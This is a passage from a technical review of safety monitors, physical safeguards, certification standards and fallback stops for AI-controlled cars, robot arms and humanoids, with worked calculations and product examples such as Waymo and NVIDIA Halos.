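The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) relies on the network much more. It corrects the commands of TransFuser v6, a later network from the same family, using the network's detected objects, overhead map of the scene and planned waypoints, along with radar measurements.

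Five rules turn this information into limits on the controls. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at high speed. For a red light, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,d}$$

where $a$ is the braking rate and $d$ is the distance to the stop line, less a safety buffer. The limit on the throttle and brake is then

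$$u_{\max} = \frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v}{v_{\text{comfort}}}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\text{comfort}}$ is a scaling constant. A value of 1 means full throttle and −1 full braking. With 18 metres left and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car can stop from 12 metres per second. If it is travelling at 15 and the constant is 6, the limit is −0.5. A network command of 0.3, which is light throttle, becomes half braking. Each rule limits only one control, so the guard simply cuts each control back to its strictest limit.

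The collision rule considers only obstacles close to the planned waypoints, so the guard doesn't brake for parked cars at the kerb. When the waypoints lead around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower corridor so that the car can complete the detour. The rule depends on the car following its waypoints, because otherwise the guard may check the wrong strip of road.

The test used Fail2Drive, a set of 100 simulated routes in two versions. One contains familiar hazards, and the other has the same hazards with a changed appearance or layout. With the guard, success rose from 70.7% to 81.3% on the unfamiliar routes and fell from 93.3% to 92.3% on the familiar ones. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The car also drove more slowly. It broke the benchmark's minimum-speed rule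 on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and ran out of time more often.

The success figures without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, whereas the researchers ran the guarded version themselves. Both versions used the same network weights, but differences between the test set-ups could account for part of the change. The researchers say the guard works with any end-to-end network that exposes the necessary signals, but they tested it with only one.

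Radar helps the guard catch some of the network's mistakes. In one case, the network treated a painted wall as open road, and the guard stopped the car because radar measured a solid object. Radar can't help if the network misses a red light. The guard also can't repair a bad plan. When the network planned a route into the oncoming lane, no permitted command made progress, so the guard kept the car stopped until time ran out. The benchmark counts this as a timeout, but on a real road another car might hit the stationary one.

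### What companies have deployed

In Waymo's robotaxis, a jointly trained model generates trajectories and a separate layer in the car checks them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this design, in which the model's parts exchange unlabelled features as well as readable objects, their attributes and road elements. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the checking layer independent and "AI-based". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if one would break a limit or risk a collision.

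It is unclear how independent the layer is. The part of the model that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so an error there could affect both. Waymo does not specify in either post whether the layer has its own sensors, training data or computer. It also gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or how many dangerous trajectories it misses. Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but this figure covers the whole service, so it doesn't measure the validation layer's contribution.

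Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai argues that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, but Waymo has a commercial interest in making it.

NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end stack does the core driving while a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. A stack here means all the software between the sensors and the controls. Because a classical stack produces its own object list and path, it could check the end-to-end stack's trajectory without access to the network's internals, but the manufacturer has to build and maintain both stacks.

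Public descriptions of the second stack differ. George's *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving* quotes a Mercedes-Benz manager who said that the car runs two AI models in parallel. This may be compatible with NVIDIA's description, since a modular stack can use neural networks for perception. However, two networks may share more errors than a network and a conventional program. The system also needs a way to choose between the stacks when they disagree. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Huang listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. This may make the choice, though how it works isn't clear from the name.

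Outside organizations have tested or assessed parts of the system. Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. The programme tests crash protection and assistance features such as emergency braking. Kani also cites a safety assessment by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, which applied United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. But he reports no comparison of the car with and without its classical stack.

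The CLA's system also requires a human driver to stay ready to intervene (electrive, *New driving assistant from Mercedes available in Germany from late 2026*, 2026). A good safety record would therefore partly reflect the driver's corrections. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes plans to use the same parallel design in robotaxis, which would be a stronger test.

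### What a readable plan costs

An interface simple enough to check leaves out information. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares a motorway beside a traffic jam with a street outside a school at the end of the day. A map of free space may show a clear lane in both, but on the school street a child may step out from between parked cars. A planner that receives only the map has no information that would make it slow down there.

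Passing unlabelled features along with the readable objects, as Waymo does, preserves such information. But the planner can then act on something missing from the object list, so a monitor that reads only the list can't fully predict or explain the movement. A developer has to give up either some information or some of the interface's control over the movement.

Checking each interface separately also works less well when modules depend on each other. For example, a car may pull out because its software predicts that another driver will yield, while that prediction assumes that the car will pull out. The plan and the prediction are consistent with each other, so both may pass their own checks. Ullrich and colleagues warn that such circular reasoning can lead to undesirable behaviour even when every value passed between modules is permissible.

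Extra steps also take time. In the Synergistic Simplex tests, the lidar took two measurements per second, so a new obstacle could go unmeasured for half a second. In the example with a detection range of 30 metres, that delay alone would lower the safe speed from 68 to about 58 kilometres per hour. Generating language takes even longer, and Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control. It uses them for slower reasoning about unusual scenes.

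Errors in the exposed scene are the most serious drawback because they can mislead both the controller and the monitor, as in a modular pipeline. The lidar detector in Synergistic Simplex and the radar in the driving guard reduce this risk because neither depends on what the network recognizes.

### What carries over to robot arms

A robot arm can use the same division of work. The controller outputs a path for the next few seconds, and the monitor compares it with the positions of people and objects, which separate depth sensors measure. The arm's controller must follow this path, and the developer can test whether it does by substituting a different path. The monitor also has to repeat the check as people move, since a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during a three-second path.

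A driving monitor uses lanes to help decide which obstacles matter. Lanes have no direct equivalent on a table, so an arm's monitor needs another way to know which object the arm is supposed to touch. KNOWS infers this from the VLA's attention, so if the VLA mistakes a hand for the cup, KNOWS can stop treating the hand as an obstacle. The reasoning behind Synergistic Simplex suggests the stricter condition that the choice of target must not depend on the same recognition step that detects hands.

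The guarantee for stationary obstacles is also less useful beside a person, whose hand may cross the arm's path at any time. Braking offers less protection when the arm is already holding or pressing on something, because the gripper can keep squeezing after the arm stops.

A car's planned path provides most of what a collision check needs, because the car should not touch anything. A robot arm has to touch the objects it handles, and its planned path does not determine how hard it will press. Suppose the gripper's target position is 5 millimetres below a rigid surface. If the low-level controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 2.5 newtons. At 20,000 newtons per metre, the same planned path produces 100 newtons. To judge whether a contact is safe, the monitor needs to know where the arm should make contact, how stiff the controller is and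 how much force the object or person can tolerate. If the surface is a few millimetres higher than the cameras measured, the force will be greater than planned, and the monitor can detect this only from a measurement during contact.

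## Physical safeguards that do not depend on the model

A motor controller can limit the force of a contact without information about why the arm is moving. If a stiff controller would press on a surface with 100 newtons, but a limit on joint torques allows only 50 at the gripper, the arm presses with 50. Speed limits, workspace limits, distance sensors and fences don't need that information either, so they still protect a person whose hand the VLA has failed to recognize.

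The table lists these safeguards from the motors outward.

| Safeguard | What it measures | What it does | Does it need the robot's intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque limit | Motor current or joint torque | Caps how hard each joint can push | No |
| Speed limit | Joint angles and how fast they change | Slows or stops an arm that moves too fast | No |
| Joint and workspace limits | Joint angles; a steel end stop measures nothing | Keep the arm out of set areas | No |
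| Force-limited contact | Joint torque, or force on a sensor | Stops the arm or makes it yield when it presses too hard | No, but it may need the weight of the held object |
| Light or compliant construction | Nothing | Softens an impact | No |
| Separation sensing | Distance between people and the arm | Slows or stops the arm before contact | No, if it assumes the arm may move straight at the person |
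| Fence with a monitored gate | Whether the gate is open | Keeps people out, and stops the arm if the gate opens | No |

### Limits on torque, speed and position

The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to its current, so a controller can limit one by limiting the other. For a single joint that pushes the gripper sideways, the force at the gripper is

$$F = \frac{\tau}{r}$$

where $\tau$ is the torque and $r$ is the distance from the joint to the gripper. A torque of 30 newton-metres gives 50 newtons at 60 centimetres, but 150 newtons at 20. A torque limit that is low enough for an outstretched arm may therefore be too high for a folded one. It also has to leave enough torque to hold up the arm and its load.

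To limit the gripper's speed, the controller calculates it from the joint speeds and the position of the tool's tip. If the tip is 80 centimetres from a turning joint and moves at 0.25 metres per second, the end of a stick that extends 40 centimetres past the tip moves at 0.375 metres per second, but the controller still calculates 0.25. Operators of conventional robots enter the tool's length and the load's weight as settings. A robot controlled by a VLA may pick up something different every minute, so engineers have to set the limits for the longest and heaviest object it could hold.

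Workspace limits can be steel end stops or boundaries in software. ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers both and also lists functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance (ISO, 2025). A software boundary needs such a function because the arm can't stop instantly. The highest safe speed depends on how much distance is left for braking. An arm that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared can move at 1 metre per second when it is 20 centimetres from the boundary, but only at 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 centimetres away. These speeds don't account for the delay before braking begins.

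### Limiting the force of a contact

When robots work so close to people that contact is likely, engineers use power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below levels that would injure someone. The standards distinguish transient contact, where an arm hits a hand that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, where the arm pins the hand against something like a table. ISO 10218-2, the companion standard for complete robot installations, gives limits for both in an annex.

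A robot can detect contact by measuring the torque at each joint and subtracting the torque needed to hold and move the arm. The remainder should come from contact. This calculation depends on the weight of the held object, so if the object is a kilogram heavier than the robot's settings assume, the estimated contact force is wrong by about 10 newtons.

A simple model shows how the arm's construction affects an impact. Treat the body part as a mass $m_H$ with a springy surface of stiffness $k$, and the arm as a mass $m_R$. The energy that goes into compressing the spring is $\tfrac12 \mu v^2$, where $v$ is the speed of the impact and

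$$\mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

A spring compressed until it pushes back with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force below a limit $F_{\max}$:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Suppose a person's chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and the limit on contact force is 280 newtons. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms can hit the chest at up to 0.63 metres per second without exceeding the limit, and a 2-kilogram arm at up to 1.28. Padding that cut the stiffness to a quarter would double both speeds. A lighter arm and padding remain in place even if all the software fails. This calculation doesn't apply to a hand pinned against a table, because the hand can't move away and the motors may keep pushing.

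Light construction and weak motors also limit what a robot can lift. Brad Porter, founder of the robot maker Cobot, accepts this limit for machines that push hospital carts and sort parts. He said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that his company doesn't need to put much energy into the space around people.

The shape of the object matters as much as the force. Twenty newtons is a firm push when spread over a square centimetre of rounded plastic, but produces a hundred times the pressure on a centimetre of knife edge a tenth of a millimetre wide. Other properties matter too, and a small hot bolt can be more dangerous to carry than a large box of tissues. This is one reason ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in ISO 10218-2 and applies "collaborative" only to a complete application, which includes the objects the robot handles.

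### How far a person must be from a moving arm

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to stop the arm before it touches anyone. A sensor, often a laser scanner, measures the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller slows or stops the arm if that person gets too close. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, explained how to calculate the minimum separation distance. ISO moved most of that specification's requirements into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which has a mandatory annex on separation distance.

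With constant speeds, the calculation in ISO/TS 15066 is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + A$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the reaction time, from the moment the person could first be detected until the brakes engage, and $T_s$ is the time the arm then takes to stop. $B$ is the distance the arm travels while braking. $A$ combines allowances for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.

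Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0. The arm takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the allowances add up to 0.20 metres. The table compares a reaction time of 0.1 seconds with one of 1.0 seconds, which a large vision-language model might need.

| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
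| Person's movement until the arm stops | 0.64 m | 2.08 m |
| Arm's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 1.00 m |
| Arm's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 3.43 m |

The slower check increases the area that must stay clear around a single point on the arm from about 4 to 37 square metres. At these speeds, every tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the required clearance. The learned verifier in *Pre-VLA* takes 184 milliseconds per check, which would add 48 centimetres. Bolla's exact simulation takes 5 to 8 seconds when it finds a problem, which would add 13 to 21 metres.

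Slowing the arm doesn't solve this. Even if the arm moved very slowly and could stop instantly, a person could walk 1.6 metres during a one-second reaction time, so the required distance would still be 1.8 metres. The person at the table with one hand near the cup is far closer than that. A slow AI check therefore can't be the last layer of protection near people. It can still make a faster safeguard stricter, for example by lowering the speed limit when a child enters the room.

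Without the arm's intended path, the fast safeguard has to allow for the possibility that the arm might move straight at the person, so it may stop an arm that is about to move away. PACS, the path-consistent filter, avoids some of these stops because it checks the path in the action chunk.

A fence does not need that assumption. It has to be strong enough and stand outside the arm's reach, and a switch on the gate has to stop the arm before anyone coming through the gate can get to the arm. According to Mint, humanoid robots from the US company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. A fence is the simplest way to make an unverified controller safe for bystanders, but it rules out the shared table in the cup example.

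### Certifying the safeguard instead of the network

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control equipment working correctly. Engineers first list the hazards, then assign each one a safety function, such as "stop the arm if a person comes within 1.09 metres". They also set how reliable each function must be, and an outside body may check that the design meets that requirement.

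ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, rates this reliability by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level depends on the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that stops the function from working when it is needed. The standard also sets requirements for redundancy and fault detection. At PL d, the probability must be below one in a million per hour, or about one failure in 114 years of continuous operation. PL b allows up to one in 100,000, or about one failure in 11 years.

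In a typical PL d design, two separate switches can each cut power to the motors. If one sticks, the other still stops the arm, and the safety controller detects the mismatch and prevents a restart.

The previous edition of ISO 10218 often required PL d for all safety functions, while the new one sets a level for each function according to its risk, as the sensor maker SICK explains in *More safety for humans and machines*. Very weak robots now form a separate Class I, for which PL b is usually enough, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Most industrial arms belong to Class II and must meet the usual higher requirements.

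Learned monitors are far from meeting these figures. If a neural network failed to detect one hand in 100, and a person reached towards the arm ten times an hour, the network would miss a hand every ten hours on average. The comparison is rough, because a performance level counts equipment faults, and separate standards test whether a sensor detects people. But it suggests how much evidence a developer would need before replacing a conventional safety sensor with a neural network.

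If the VLA performs no safety function, nobody has to prove that it reaches PL d. Engineers assume that it may command any movement at any time, and they design the safeguards to keep even the worst movement within the limits. Simplex uses the same idea. *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) recognizes this arrangement. It covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, AI inside a safety function, and AI used to develop one. Because it is a technical report, it describes methods and sets no requirements.

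A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Its first part will contain requirements, its second guidance and its third worked examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026, and two months later NVIDIA still called the specification "upcoming". Developers who want to put a neural network inside a safety function therefore have little settled guidance so far.

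Engineers who leave the VLA uncertified need a risk assessment that covers everything the arm could do within its limits, including with objects that people leave within reach. Unlike an older robot that only packs boxes, a VLA that accepts any instruction may pick up a pair of scissors, and a force limit chosen for cardboard boxes won't make that safe. The engineers have to keep such objects away from the robot or set much stricter limits.

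### What EU law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers robot arms but generally not cars. Its strictest category includes machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. Manufacturers must have these systems assessed by a third party, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. If the learned safety system is built into a machine, only that system needs the assessment. A VLA that moves an arm guarded by a conventional separation monitor would not fall into this category merely because it is a neural network.

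The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also the far more common ones that learn only during training. Under the narrower definition, a person detector whose parameters no longer change would avoid the strictest category. It would probably still belong to a second category, which covers devices for detecting people and has its own assessment procedures.

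Under other rules, which apply to the whole control system, errors in its logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A VLA should therefore be unable to raise its own speed limit.

Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". A workspace limit can enforce the movement space, but none of the safeguards in this section can enforce the task, since an arm could put a knife in a toy basket without leaving its permitted space. Where relevant, such machines must also tell operators what they are going to do and why, which is difficult for a controller that outputs only action chunks.

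Physical safeguards may make it easier to update a VLA. Under the regulation, an unplanned software change counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs further protection. If the safeguards already account for the worst movement the arm can make, a new version of the VLA is less likely to count as a substantial modification. It could still count as one if it handles objects that the old version couldn't.

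The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of technical obligations for some of these systems. A July 2026 amendment removed them for machinery. According to the French occupational-safety organization EUROGIP, manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act, but the EU must write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

### Products with AI inside the safety function

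A conventional scanner usually can't distinguish a person from a box, so it stops the robot for both. Some companies want to avoid the unnecessary stops by putting AI perception into the safety function. On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, computer hardware and software for industrial robots, including humanoids.

Its computer, IGX Thor, runs neural networks on the main processors and safety logic on a separate set of processors with their own power and clocks. NVIDIA also offers a design for warehouses, which works as follows:

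1. Fixed cameras send images to a neural network that detects and tracks people and vehicles.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images that are out of distribution, for example because a light has failed.
3. Another program combines detections from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A program with fixed rules, running on the separate processors, can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off its onboard safeguards.

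The last option is for places such as truck trailers, where an autonomous forklift's own sensors may wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, making it move very slowly or stop. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the onboard safeguards. It switches them on again when someone enters the area or the monitor in step 2 detects a problem.

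This makes safety depend much more on the AI than if the AI could only stop the robot. Suppose the cameras miss one person in 1,000 and the forklift's own scanner misses one in 10,000, independently of each other. If either can stop the forklift, both miss the same person once in 10 million cases. If the cameras can switch off the scanner, the one person in 1,000 whom the cameras miss is unprotected. The monitor in step 2 should catch some of the conditions that cause misses, but a network can also miss a person in a clear, familiar image.

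Outside bodies have inspected parts of Halos, mostly without certifying a complete robot. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. At the June launch, it was still inspecting IGX Thor and the Halos software for "functional safety certification readiness". Another inspection company, TÜV SÜD, had already inspected the chip and the base software against ISO 26262, a standard for cars. In a February 2026 product brief, NVIDIA calls its development process "compliant" with that standard but only "compatible" with IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page describes the IGX hardware as certified and refers readers to third-party documents for the configuration and scope.

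Agility is the first company to use Halos in a humanoid. It is building IGX Thor and the base software into its own system for detecting people near its robot Digit. The system did not have final certification at the launch. NVIDIA's inspection lab will examine it, and then an outside body will decide whether to certify it. The US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the lab, but NVIDIA still has a commercial interest in products built on its hardware.

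Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in February that SGS Fimko, a Finnish certification company, had certified its MR-1 robot arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all safety features at PL d. Built-in sensors measure the distance to moving objects, and the arm slows down when something comes near. The company credits "Physical AI", but it doesn't specify whether a neural network performs any of the certified functions.

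Mantis Robotics says that the arm can work without a fence at up to 10 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, an arm at that speed would travel one metre before it began to brake, so it has to move much more slowly near people. The announcement doesn't give the arm's speed when someone is beside it. The certificate covers the robot itself, so whoever installs it still has to assess the complete application, including the objects in its gripper.

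### What the safeguards cost and what they miss

Companies publish few measurements of how much these safeguards reduce the amount of work robots get done. NVIDIA says that its warehouse design increases throughput but gives no number. Mantis Robotics claims to have removed the trade-off between safety and speed but has not published cycle times. Gupta's simulated tests of speed and position limits found no significant loss of task success, but the tests were too small to rule out a loss.

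A speed limit can roughly halve an arm's output. Suppose an arm moves a cup in four movements of half a metre each, and spends another 4 seconds gripping and releasing. Ignoring acceleration, the task takes 6 seconds at 1 metre per second and 12 seconds at 0.25 metres per second, so the slower arm moves 300 cups an hour instead of 600. Separation monitoring lets the arm work at full speed while nobody is near, but in a busy room it may spend much of the day waiting. Force limits can rule out some tasks, such as opening a tight jar.

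A slow and gentle movement can still do harm. A gripper moving at 0.25 metres per second and pushing with 20 newtons can slide a cup across a table or tip boiling water onto someone's lap. The measurements at the joints may be almost the same in both cases, so tighter limits on speed and force would stop both movements or neither.

The industrial standards also leave out many of the places where companies want to use VLAs. ISO 10218 is for workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, and excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach. It also doesn't cover how a mobile robot drives or walks. Home robot developers can borrow the methods, but a contact limit meant for adult workers may be too high for a child. Most of these safeguards protect people by stopping the robot, which can be dangerous if it is holding a pan of hot oil or needs power to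 stay upright.

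## What the robot should do when a check fails

When a check fails, a fallback has to take over from the VLA, and a monitor protects people only as well as that fallback does. Suppose the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of dangerous actions, and the fallback causes harm in a fraction $f$ of the cases where it takes over. If every missed action also causes harm, the share of dangerous actions that end in harm is

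$$(1-c) + c\,f$$

With $c = 0.99$ and $f = 0.1$, this is 10.9%. Raising $c$ to 0.999 lowers it only to 10.1%, whereas halving $f$ lowers it to 6.0%. False alarms trigger the fallback too, so a dangerous fallback can hurt someone even when the VLA's action was harmless.

The fallback should bring the robot to a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing harm. A fixed-base arm that is holding nothing can usually stop where it is. A robot that is carrying something hot, pressing on a person or balancing on two legs may have to keep moving until it reaches a safe state.

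### Three ways to stop an arm

Robot makers use three stop categories from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | Motor power | Movement while stopping | When it suits a fixed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | The safety system or motor control has a fault, so a controlled stop may not work |
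| 1 | On until the arm has stopped, then off | The motors slow the arm, usually along its path | Someone presses the emergency stop, or the monitor crashes |
| 2 | On throughout | The motors slow the arm and then hold it still | A person comes too close, or one action chunk fails a check |

Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that when the power is cut, a drive coasts to a stop unless an outside force acts on it. Robot arms therefore have brakes in their joints. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop can take an arm off its programmed path. For example, if the elbow stops before the shoulder, the gripper may swing into a hand that the path would have missed. Braking with the motors also gives a more repeatable stopping distance, according to ABB's *Robot stopping functions* (2022), because the friction in mechanical brakes varies. A separation monitor needs that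 distance to calculate how far away people must stay.

A Category 2 stop is the most convenient for a monitor that intervenes often, because the arm can continue without a restart. But the safety system has to keep checking that the arm isn't moving. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, describes an immediate stop, similar to an emergency stop, if anything moves during the standstill.

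A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* notes that the stop must be category 0 or 1. ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015) also requires that it create no additional hazards and that nobody have to consider its effects before pressing the button. Engineers therefore have to consider those effects in advance, which is harder when a VLA controls the robot, because the robot might be holding almost anything.

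### Carrying a hot pan past a child

In the hot-pan scenario from Kim and colleagues, the robot can either freeze or carry the pan slowly to a more distant surface, as long as it stays at least 1.0 metre from the child. A distance of 0.3 metres would be enough if the only aim were to avoid a collision.

Suppose the child is 2 metres from the pan and walks towards it at 0.5 metres per second. If the arm freezes, the child comes within 1.0 metre after two seconds and can touch the pan after four. If the arm instead carries the pan directly away at 0.25 metres per second to a counter 0.8 metres further on, it arrives after 3.2 seconds, with the child still 1.2 metres away. The pan is still hot, so the robot should put it where the child can't reach it.

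If the child runs at 1.5 metres per second, continuing no longer works, because the gap shrinks to 1.0 metre in 0.8 seconds and the pan moves only 20 centimetres in that time. Kim and colleagues would then have the robot reject the plan or ask a person, but it would still be holding the pan. The least bad option is probably to keep the pan level and out of the child's reach while sounding an alarm.

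The way the arm slows down matters as well. Under steady braking at a rate $a$, the surface of a liquid settles at a slope of

$$\frac{a}{g}$$

where $g$ here is gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. In a pan 24 centimetres wide, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared would raise the oil at the front edge by about 3 centimetres, enough to spill from a fairly full pan. At 0.5 metres per second squared, the rise is 0.6 centimetres, but stopping from half a metre per second takes 25 centimetres instead of 5. Sloshing changes the exact figures, but a stop that is short enough to avoid a collision may still throw hot oil over someone.

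To continue safely, the robot needs power, a working arm and gripper, and up-to-date measurements of the child's position. It also has to recognize that the pan is hot. Kim and colleagues' monitors for this kind of hazard include language models, but a temperature sensor on the gripper would be simpler. Alternatively, the robot could keep 1.0 metre from children whatever it is carrying.

Even freezing is safe only if the gripper keeps hold of the pan when the arm loses power. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the arm's safety system does not monitor the gripper or its cable. ISO 13850 notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as the magnetic chucks that hold metal parts, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. A gripper that needs power to stay closed may have to keep running for the same reason.

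### Pressing on a person

If an arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, stopping may leave the hand trapped. In the earlier example, the controller has a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre and a target 5 millimetres below the surface, so a category 2 stop that keeps this target also keeps the force of 100 newtons. Cutting the power locks the joints. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* describes having to push or pull an unpowered arm hard to overcome its brakes, and a person with one hand trapped may not be able to do that.

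OSHA lists an accident in which a robot pinned a worker between the back of its arm and a post. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not interfere with the release of trapped people, so the design needs to include a way to free them.

For robots that limit contact forces, ABB recommends a category 1 stop that doesn't try to stay on the path, because it stops the arm as fast as possible and minimizes the force. The arm can then back away along the last few centimetres of its path. In the example, moving the target up by 5 millimetres removes the force. Backing away needs working motors, joint sensors and a short record of recent positions, but no learned controller. If the gripper has closed on the person's fingers, it must open before the arm retreats, or it will drag the hand along.

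### Stopping in a traffic lane

A stationary car may be in more danger than a moving one. A driver who approaches from behind at 30 metres per second, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it unless there is room to steer around it.

Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but it requires working steering, brakes and a way to locate the lane and nearby cars. If the main perception system has failed, the fallback needs a second one, which may also be a neural network. The car could instead store a checked path to the shoulder while everything still works, much as Black-Box Simplex stores a safe sequence of commands. It can follow this path for a few seconds without new camera images, but it may hit a vehicle that has stopped there since the check.

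### Why a humanoid may fall

A walking humanoid has to keep moving its feet and joints to stay upright. Once its centre of mass is no longer above its feet, gravity accelerates the fall. For a small horizontal offset $x$ and a centre of mass at height $h$, a simple model gives

$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{h}\,x$$

At a height of 1 metre, the offset doubles about every 0.22 seconds once the fall is under way. If the motors lose power, the legs can't step or push to correct it. Locked joints would keep the knees from folding, but the robot could still topple as one rigid piece.

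A falling humanoid releases a lot of energy. 4NE1, a humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics, weighs 80 kilograms (176 pounds), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules. The 10-kilogram arm in the earlier contact example had about 2 joules at its highest permitted speed. A person underneath the humanoid would not absorb all of the energy from the fall, but would probably absorb far more than 2 joules. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the Journal that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

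Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, also argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 stop takes away a walking robot's ability to catch itself or come down under control. He wants robots to slow down, reroute or pause before they resort to an emergency stop. His company sells safety controls, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the physics of falling supports his objection to category 0.

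There are four main ways to deal with the risk:

| Approach | What must keep working | Does it rely on another learned controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled descent: kneel or fold up, then cut the power | Battery, leg motors, balance sensors and descent controller, until the robot is down | Only if the developer trained the descent controller |
| Active stabilisation: stay standing | The same hardware and a balance controller, for as long as the robot stands | Only if the balance controller is a learned one |
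| Wheeled base | Wheel brakes, but no balance control within set limits on load, slope and braking | No |
| Reserved fall zone | A fence, or sensors that detect people in time for the robot to get down | Not with a fence; sensors may use a neural network, and the descent may be learned |

Neura's founder says that 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. The proposal is sensible, but the Journal reports no tests of it. The fault that triggers the descent may also prevent it, because a humanoid with a dead knee motor may be unable to kneel, and one with a dead battery can't use any of its motors.

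Active stabilisation avoids the fall but doesn't bring the robot to a state where it can safely lose power. It is most useful for giving people time to move away. If the VLA moves only the arms and a separate program balances the legs, a monitor can disconnect the VLA without making the robot fall. If one network controls the whole body, disconnecting it also removes balance control, and a second controller has to take over almost immediately.

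A wheeled base is the simplest fallback where the job doesn't require legs, but the robot can still tip over when it brakes. Suppose the combined centre of mass of the robot and its load is 0.5 metres high and, with the arm stretched forward, only 12 centimetres behind the front wheels. Braking harder than about 2.4 metres per second squared would then tip the robot over. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.3 metres raises this limit to about 3.9. Dexmate, a US company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base. Its co-founder told the Journal that this makes the robot so stable that "it will not fall", but that depends on how far it reaches and how hard it brakes.

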